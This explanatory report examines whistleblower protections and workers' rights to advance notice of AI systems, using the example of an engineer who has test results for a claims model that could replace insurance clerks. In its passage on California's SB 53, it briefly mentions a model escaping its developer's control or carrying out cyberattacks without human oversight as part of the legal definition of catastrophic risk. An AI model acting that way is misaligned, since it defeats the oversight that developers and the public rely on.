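The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They are also immune if they include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity extends to contractors and consultants, and it applies under state trade-secret laws as well as federal law.

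A union is not on the list, so telling union officials in confidence doesn't help the engineer. Telling the union's lawyer wouldn't help either, unless the purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and expected job loss is not a violation in itself. Even if the engineer has found a violation, the word "solely" could cause trouble. If she reports it to a regulator mainly because she hopes the news will reach the clerks, the company may dispute her purpose.

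### California's Senate Bill 53

California's Senate Bill 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, protects some AI company employees who report dangers that are not yet illegal. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

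Even large-scale job loss doesn't meet this definition. If 17,000 insurance clerks earning $60,000 each were laid off, they would lose just over $1 billion a year in pay. But lost future wages are not obviously lost property, layoffs at different insurers would not be a single incident, and a model that processes claims as its owner intends has not escaped control.

The rule on catastrophic risks covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition unprecedented. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it could cover only a few members of the safety team, or much of a company's staff, since anyone in information security helps prevent model theft. A court may have to decide how broadly it applies. The law does not cover contractors,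 although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate the problem, according to the text on FindLaw. She doesn't get the same protection if she reports to a union or a journalist. If the company retaliates, she has to show that her report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. That burden on the company would substantially help the employee in a dispute like the one over the OpenAI executive.

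Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. Directors could learn about dangerous models this way, but they would not necessarily learn that a safe model was about to replace thousands of clerks.

California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. That includes violations of SB 53, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. LawAI considers that far too little to deter a company of this size, but an employee can also sue for damages.

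### The federal AI whistleblower bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover more people and more subjects. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or someone in authority at their own company, but the bill does not list unions or the press.

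Job loss isn't on the list of subjects. A union lawyer might argue that mass layoffs endanger public health because losing a job can make people ill, but a court would probably want a more direct danger. The bill would help more if an employer used AI to break existing labor law. For example, an engineer might learn that a customer was using her company's system to pick out union supporters for dismissal. She could report that as a violation of federal law committed while using AI, but the violation would be the attack on the union.

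Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation could win her job back, twice her lost pay, and damages that include legal costs. No employment contract could take these rights away. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the bill offers no reward for coming forward, and that an AI employee may already have protection under securities law if her company misleads investors about its technology. An engineer might use that route if she knew her employer had lied to investors about how much office work its model could do. The law would protect her for reporting the lie, though office clerks could benefit if the case became public.

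The bill went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to *S. 1792* on the tracker Legisletter. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. Congress had not passed the rules by September 16, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still asking senators to pay attention to whistleblower protections.

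Other federal proposals were weaker on this point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticized the draft Great American AI Act for protecting only people who report violations of federal law, whom state laws often protect already. *Congress moves at tech pace* was more favorable, because the draft's protections covered the whole industry and no contract could waive them. Both judgments are reasonable, since the draft protected many people but few kinds of disclosure. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, had no whistleblower protections when Representative Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026.

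By early December, Congress was considering a revised FRONTIER Act and two other major AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. California's protections could therefore remain if one of the bills passed in that form.

### Whistleblowers under European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from August 2026. The directive protects current and former employees and contractors, and can protect colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted a chapter that includes whistleblower protections, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*.

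A worker can report inside the company or directly to an authority. She can go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. She may also do so if she has good reason to think that the authority would not deal with the breach or that reporting to it would bring retaliation. A European engineer therefore has a protected way to reach journalists that American law doesn't generally offer. But she must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law, and replacing workers with AI does not by itself breach the AI Act. (An employer that ignored a legal duty to inform workers about a system would be a different matter.)

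European trade-secret law is more useful to unions. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has an exception for workers who disclose a secret to their own representatives, if the representatives need it to do their job. This probably would not cover an AI company's engineer who contacted a union of insurance clerks, because that union does not represent her. It could cover one of the insurer's own programmers who was testing the model and told her works council. Unions in Europe may therefore be more likely to learn about a product from technical staff at the company buying it than from the people who built it.

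### An engineer with an unreleased claims model

The imaginary insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 claims clerks. An engineer at an American AI company has seen an unreleased model process 10,000 old claims and match the clerks' decisions on 8,500 of them. Her company plans to release the model in six months, and the insurer has asked to try it. The clerks' contract talks will end in four weeks.

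| Whom she tells | Protection | Main risk | Use to the clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Good for a suspected violation of law, poor for expected job losses alone | Dismissal if her report falls outside the law | Small, since regulators don't bargain and may keep reports confidential |
| A journalist | Very little | Dismissal and a lawsuit, with larger damages if publication destroys the secret | Possibly large, but the insurer finds out at the same time |
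| The clerks' union | Uncertain, and probably none for confidential test results | Dismissal and a lawsuit, perhaps against the union too | Greatest, if she calls before the talks end |
| Her colleagues | Fairly good if they may see the results and are acting together over working conditions | Dismissal if she counts as a supervisor | None unless the group persuades the company to act |

Telling the state's insurance regulator becomes a better choice if the test shows that the model rejects claims the insurer must pay, because the engineer might then reasonably suspect a future breach of insurance law. She would still need advice on whether whistleblower law covers a violation that hasn't happened yet, by a company that isn't her employer. An investigation might delay the product, which would help the clerks even if nobody told them about it.

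A journalist may be able to keep an employee's name secret, and many states limit when courts can force reporters to identify a source. But her employer can still check who opened the test results. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from firing her, because it restricts only the government.

The engineer can reduce the risk of speaking to the union by changing what she says. If she tells its research director that published tests show AI models doing well at office work, and that any union in insurance should ask employers what they are testing, she has revealed nothing secret. If she says that her company's next model matched clerks on 85% of claims, she has probably disclosed a trade secret. If she says only that this particular insurer has asked to try the model, she may still have broken her contract.

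The general advice could prompt the union to use its right to information. To avoid identifying one customer, the engineer could give the same advice to every union in the industry, preferably after a lawyer has checked it. But a union that hears only general advice may not see why it should give up part of a pay raise this month for a clause on automation.

Her colleagues could help without disclosing anything outside the company. Twenty engineers might sign an internal letter asking management to notify unions before releasing products that could replace many union members. They would have a stronger claim to have acted together than one engineer on the phone, though management could reply that the letter was about product strategy and not the engineers' working conditions. They would also have to persuade a company that hoped to sell to the insurer.

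### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep test results private. A competitor that learned of the claims model could rush out its own version or approach the insurer first. Thieves might also use leaked details to decide which model was worth stealing. If a company is publicly traded, news of an unreleased product could move its share price, and anyone who traded on a confidential tip could be charged with insider trading. Union officials who also help manage a pension fund would be at particular risk.

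Early results are also easy to misunderstand. The claims model disagreed with the clerks on 1,500 of 10,000 cases. If nobody can tell beforehand which cases those will be, someone may have to check all 10,000, and few clerks would lose their jobs. If the model can flag 2,000 doubtful cases that include nearly all of its mistakes, people need to handle only those, and the insurer might need far fewer clerks. An engineer who reported only the 85% agreement rate would leave out what matters most to the union, which is whether the model's mistakes can be identified in advance.

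The company might also cancel the model. If the union had already given up half a percentage point on a $60 million payroll in return for protection, each clerk would lose an average of $300 a year over a product that never went on sale. The clause could still be useful against a later model, so the risk of cancellation is a reason for the engineer to explain how uncertain she is, but not a strong reason to say nothing.

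### A channel for affected workers

The argument for telling workers is that companies already show unreleased products to selected outsiders. An insurer's managers might see the claims model under a confidentiality agreement while they are negotiating with clerks who have never heard of it. The clerks would bear most of the harm from a bad contract.

AI companies could brief unions under the same kind of confidentiality agreement. But union officers might then be unable to tell members why they wanted a particular clause. The Hollywood writers' guild has the same problem after its confidential meetings with studios. Officers could still propose the clause, and members could still vote on the contract, but members would have to trust the officers.

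A company would also be reluctant to start alone. Insurers might avoid a supplier that alerted their clerks' union and buy from a rival that kept quiet. John Snyder had a similar problem when he paid into a fund for displaced workers and his competitors did not. A rule for all large AI companies would remove this disadvantage, at least among those it could reach.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for such a channel, though some proposals could form part of one. "A Right to Warn" proposed letting staff raise concerns with an independent expert organization, which could include people who understand collective bargaining. The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan introduced it, would have created a confidential system that accepted reports of AI incidents from developers and the public. Congress could build a similar system for reports of expected effects on jobs. The Great American AI Act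 had a section on access to labor market data, but statistics about an occupation are less useful to a negotiator than notice that a product is coming.

Congress could also amend the Grassley bill to protect reports of large expected job losses and name someone who could receive them. The Department of Labor would be an obvious choice, since the bill already assigns it retaliation complaints. Congress would also need to extend the trade-secret immunity, which currently requires a suspected violation of law. The department would need permission to pass a summary to the unions concerned, since otherwise the warning would not reach them.

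The summary could leave out how the model works, who has tested it and which company built it. For the claims model, the notice might describe a system for routine insurance claims that could go on sale within six to twelve months and cost an insurer with 1,000 clerks between $2 million and $5 million a year. Competitors would learn something from this, though less than from the test results, and the clerks' negotiators would know they needed a clause in the contract they were about to sign.

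## Workers' standing rights to be told about new systems

A union would not have to depend on an engineer willing to risk her job if employers were required to announce new systems. Many European employers have this duty, but American employers generally have it only if a union contract includes it.

### When American employers must bargain over automation

American law has not settled whether an employer must bargain over a decision to automate or only over its effects. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's. The work stayed the same, and the company mainly wanted to cut labor costs, which its union could have helped it do. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately that the duty to bargain did not extend to a decision to "invest in labor-saving machinery".

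In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a cleaning company did not have to bargain before dropping a customer, even though workers lost their jobs as a result. An employer must bargain over such decisions only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court left automation to be decided on the facts of later cases.

A union has its best argument when software takes over the same work employees were doing and the employer's main aim is to cut labor costs, because the union can offer other savings. Its argument is weaker if the employer is making a large investment or changing what it sells. Many contracts also contain a management-rights clause, in which the union has already agreed to leave such decisions to the employer.

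Under the 1981 ruling, employers must bargain over effects at "a meaningful time". An insurer that begins bargaining with its clerks' union only after installing a claims system may already have filled the jobs that displaced clerks could have moved to.

### What a union can ask to see

In 1964 union members at Acme Industrial, an Illinois manufacturer, noticed machines leaving their plant, and the company refused to tell the union where they were going. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that the union was entitled to information that would help it decide whether to pursue a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract.

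The clerks' union could use the same right to ask for the supplier's proposal, the test results, the installation timetable and any forecast of staffing. It would have to explain why it needed them, because the law presumes relevance only for information about the workers' own pay and conditions. The insurer could insist on a confidentiality agreement before handing over a supplier's secrets. But software arrives without a visible delivery, so the clerks might never notice there was anything to request.

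Even a union that knows what to ask may wait a long time for an answer. The NewsGuild of NY complained that The New York Times had not answered three requests about its use of AI, sent on March 26, April 22 and May 6, 2026. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that the newspaper would respond "in due course", as it had to more than 80 other requests from the union. The Times may well answer most requests properly, but a union in contract talks needs the answers before the talks end.

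The NLRB can order an employer to comply, but it acts slowly. Sara Steffens, a former officer of the communications workers' union, told a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Sara Steffens*) that the board had a backlog of more than 15,000 cases and that a worker's complaint typically took more than 400 days to become a formal charge. That wait is longer than the six months the imaginary insurer needs to install its system.

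### Why the 1988 law comes late

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, or WARN Act, requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before people lose their jobs in a plant closing or mass layoff. By the time they give notice, employers have usually chosen, bought and tested the new system, so workers have time to look for other jobs but little chance to influence the purchase.

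The law also does not cover some large cuts. A layoff counts as a mass layoff if it eliminates at least 500 jobs at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the site's workers. If all 1,000 of the insurer's clerks work in one building and it dismisses 300 of them, or 30%, it does not have to give them notice under the federal law. It would have to give notice if it dismissed 334. If it stops replacing people who leave, it does not have to give notice however many jobs disappear.

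Since October 2026, Connecticut employers that report a layoff have also had to disclose whether it stems from AI or another technological change. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) advises them to set up a process for deciding whether AI was responsible "in whole or in part". These disclosures may help unions elsewhere see which jobs are at risk, but employers judge their own motives and the affected workers have already lost their jobs.

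### A software purchase in Germany

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council. It is separate from the union and may not call a strike, but it has legal rights that an American union would have to win in a contract.

Suppose the insurer is in Cologne and its managers start considering the claims system in the spring of 2028. The Works Constitution Act requires them to inform the works council while they are still planning, hand over the relevant documents, and discuss the plan early enough for the council's suggestions to affect it. Since 2021 the Act has explicitly mentioned plans to use AI. The managers would break the law if they signed with the supplier before telling the council.

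The council's members are mostly claims clerks, who may not understand the supplier's documents. Before 2021, works councils could bring in outside experts at the employer's expense only if they showed that they needed one. Since that year's reform, they no longer have to show this when they have to assess AI. The council and the insurer must still agree on the person, the task and the fee, and a labor court can decide if they don't. Ten days of an expert's time at €1,500 a day would cost €15,000, compared with €3 million for a year's use of the software.

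The expert could check whether the system flags its own likely mistakes, which matters most for the number of jobs. The expert might also find that the system records how long each clerk takes to correct a decision. The council could then use its strongest power, because a German employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Formally, the council can use this power only to set terms on monitoring, but an insurer in a hurry might also offer retraining to avoid months before the board.

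If the insurer then wants to dismiss 300 clerks, it must negotiate with the council over whether and how to do so. It can eventually go ahead without agreement, but it cannot avoid a social plan, which sets severance pay and other help for those affected. The conciliation board can impose one. If the insurer instead leaves posts empty as people retire, there may be nobody to compensate. The council would still know, because the employer must also share its staffing plans, including how many people it expects to need.

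These rights are limited. An employer that conceals a plan from the works council can be fined at most €10,000, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have a council. The council's power over monitoring also does not cover every use of AI. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did there.

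### Other European rules

European Union law sets a lower minimum. Under a 2002 directive, larger employers must inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organized. Countries can go further, as Norway had already done in the 1970s. French works councils can hire experts to study new technology, and courts sometimes enforce consultation firmly. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it had started testing on staff before the consultation ended.

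The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" system at work, a category that includes software for hiring people, evaluating them or deciding whom to dismiss. Software that only settles insurance claims is not used to manage workers, so an insurer could replace its clerks with it without triggering this duty. The older laws on works councils are more useful to those clerks.

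### What American unions won in 2025 and 2026

The journalists' union, the NewsGuild, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms, its president told Axios. Its contract at Politico required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would significantly affect members' work, and human oversight of AI used in reporting. Management introduced tools without meeting those terms, and the tools made errors. The union enforced the terms through arbitration, which it won in late 2025. Management then dismantled the tools.

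The union contract at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools. It also requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Video game performers struck for almost a year before their 2025 agreement, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). Employers now need performers' informed consent to use digital replicas of them, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike.

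Unions have also won AI clauses for people who don't work at a desk. In June 2026, UFCW's *Food Service Workers in New York Secure AI Protections With New Contract* (2026) announced AI terms for a catering company's employees at Iona University. In March, the AAUP (2026), the national association of professors, published a collection of clauses that professors' unions can copy, along with a bargaining wish list.

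Some unions prefer a standing committee to a list of banned uses. A committee can deal with systems that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. National Nurses United seeks committees under nurses' control. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, over 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. A committee's value depends on what happens when the two sides disagree, because if it can only discuss a problem, management still makes the decision.

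These gains are still exceptions. Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025. In June of that year, SpaceDaily quoted a labor researcher who called contract-by-contract improvement "a long, slow process".

### The clerical workers' report at Yale

Yale's clerical and technical workers already had a notice clause in their contract when the university introduced Clarity in late 2024, an AI platform that gives staff access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their union, Local 34, filed a grievance because Yale had not given it the 90 days' notice that Deminne says the contract requires.

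In the *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) between Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35, Yale promises only that it "will endeavor" to give at least 90 days' notice of technology that will reduce staff or substantially change their jobs. If the union asks, Yale must demonstrate the technology, explain the expected consequences and negotiate over the effects. If they can't agree, Yale may go ahead, and the union can take only the effects to arbitration. If Yale gives no notice, it can argue that it tried to, or that nobody expected a voluntary tool to change anyone's job, and the union can reply that the lack of any notice shows Yale made little effort.

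In October 2026 Local 34-UNITE HERE published *Artificial University*, its own account of what had happened since. The report covers 3,933 workers and combines membership records, members' descriptions of their jobs and a survey from March 2025. Of the 2,455 people who answered the survey, 719 (29%) said their departments used AI or automation. That figure measures how far the technology had spread a few months after Clarity's release. It does not measure lost jobs, and one answer could cover anything from a chatbot to an automatic form.

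Tamera Sternberger, a union member in Yale's fundraising office, said she used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Since the fall of 2025, she said, her managers have done nearly all of this with AI, and she now moves equipment and sets up rooms for events. Another member, a fundraiser who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, said using AI had become mandatory by April 2025, though Yale calls it voluntary. A third member, administrative assistant Dana Greene, said her manager encouraged her to ask Clarity about travel policy before asking the manager. The union asks who would be responsible for a costly booking error if Clarity got the policy wrong.

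The union's main finding is that Yale is losing clerical jobs by not replacing people who quit or retire. Membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025. If the report's figure of 3,933 covers the same group, the union had lost 179 members, or about 4%, by the time the report was published. But Yale froze hiring in June 2025 and offered staff an incentive to retire the following April, and either measure would have reduced the number of clerks even without AI. The union was also negotiating a contract, so it had reason to present the decline as a threat.

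If Clarity helped managers get by with empty posts they would otherwise have fought to fill, AI may have added to the effect of the freeze. One way to test this would be to see whether departments that use AI heavily refill fewer posts after the freeze than those that hardly use it. At a rally on October 14, a member said she was doing work that three people used to do, and that understaffing pushed her to use Clarity.

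The existing contract does more for workers Yale lays off than for jobs it leaves unfilled. Before a layoff, a manager and the union work through a checklist that includes the question "Has technology replaced a need for the Staff Member?", but nobody has to ask that when a clerk retires. A joint committee may discuss unfilled jobs on the central campus, but it cannot make Yale fill them.

One possible remedy in the same agreement is the "one-for-one" rule for Local 35, which represents Yale's service and maintenance workers. Under this rule, Yale must replace people who leave certain facilities jobs, though the university and the union have disagreed about exactly what it requires. A similar rule for clerks would address the loss that Local 34 describes, but would cost Yale the savings it could otherwise make. Yale's unions are pushing for AI protections (Glesby, 2026, *Yale labor unions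 push for AI protections*), and the current contract expires on January 17, 2027.

### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

The Economic Policy Institute, a research organization with close ties to unions, wants Congress to make it easier to win such clauses. In a brief of November 30, 2026, it recommended the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would increase penalties on employers that break labor law. The institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also proposes banning the most harmful uses of AI at work, removing obstacles that AI creates to worker voice, and helping people find better jobs.

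The PRO Act would matter most to workers without a union. If a new union and the employer had not agreed on a first contract after 90 days of bargaining, the dispute would go to mediation, and if that failed for another 30 days, to binding arbitration. If the insurer's clerks had formed a union on January 1, 2027, they could reach arbitration that May, more than a year before the claims system went on sale. At the current average pace, they would have a contract less than three months before the system went on sale. The act would not require the employer to disclose a planned purchase, so the clerks would still have to bargain for a notice clause.

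In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urged unions on December 2 to press the incoming Democratic Congress to pass the bill, which President Trump could still veto.

### Employers' objections

The Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut, accepts some protections against biased or unaccountable decisions by software. But it suspects that unions want to ensure that "no major workplace technology advances without union-approved conditions". Employers worry that negotiation will slow them down while competitors without unions go ahead.

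The imaginary insurer expects to save $15 million a year, so waiting an extra 90 days would cost it about $3.7 million. But if it tells the union on the day it signs with the supplier, the 90 days run during the six-month installation and cost it nothing. Delay is a bigger concern under rules like Germany's, where an employer may have to wait for a conciliation board, or if every software update requires a notice period. A clause can avoid requiring notice for every update by covering only changes that substantially affect jobs, as Yale's does, although the two sides may then argue about what is substantial.

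Experts and meetings are a greater financial burden for small employers. A €15,000 expert is a minor expense for an insurer with 1,000 clerks, but could cost a firm with 20 employees more than the software. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which includes a case study of Deutsche Telekom, argues that limits on employers can be beneficial by encouraging them to invest in workers' skills. This is plausible where customers pay for quality, but less so for an insurer whose customers care only about price.

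### Unions inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies could also use collective rights to influence what their employers build and disclose. In the spring of 2025 about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London sought to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's business with the Israeli government and to its recent decision to drop a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In May 2026 DeepMind's union members in London voted to ask Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, as their joint representatives.

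Their demands included a renewed commitment against weapons, an independent ethics oversight body, and the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. It is unclear whether Google has since recognized the unions. If an employer refuses, a British union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order recognition if enough workers want it. But the order normally requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still decline to discuss military contracts or its customers' plans to cut jobs.

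In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has organized Google employees and contractors since 2021, but Google does not bargain with it. The union has tried to organize workers at a contractor, GlobalLogic, who rated the answers of Google's AI products. More than 200 of these raters lost their jobs in 2025, and some believed their ratings had been training a system to do the rating. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a recognized staff union.

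The DeepMind staff have organized against weapons that would be aimed at people outside the company, but they have not made a similar demand for workers whose jobs Google's products may replace. A union answers to its own members, and many AI engineers own shares that gain value when their company sells more software. The contracts at Microsoft's game studios likewise protect the studios' own workers, not the staff of companies that buy Microsoft's AI.

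The parent unions also represent other kinds of workers. The Communication Workers Union represents telephone and postal workers in Britain, and Unite has members in banks and insurance companies. The Alphabet Workers Union belongs to the Communications Workers of America, which represents call center staff. Without revealing anything confidential, an engineer could help call center workers write a request for information, and propose that the engineers' own union ask the company to give other unions notice of its products.
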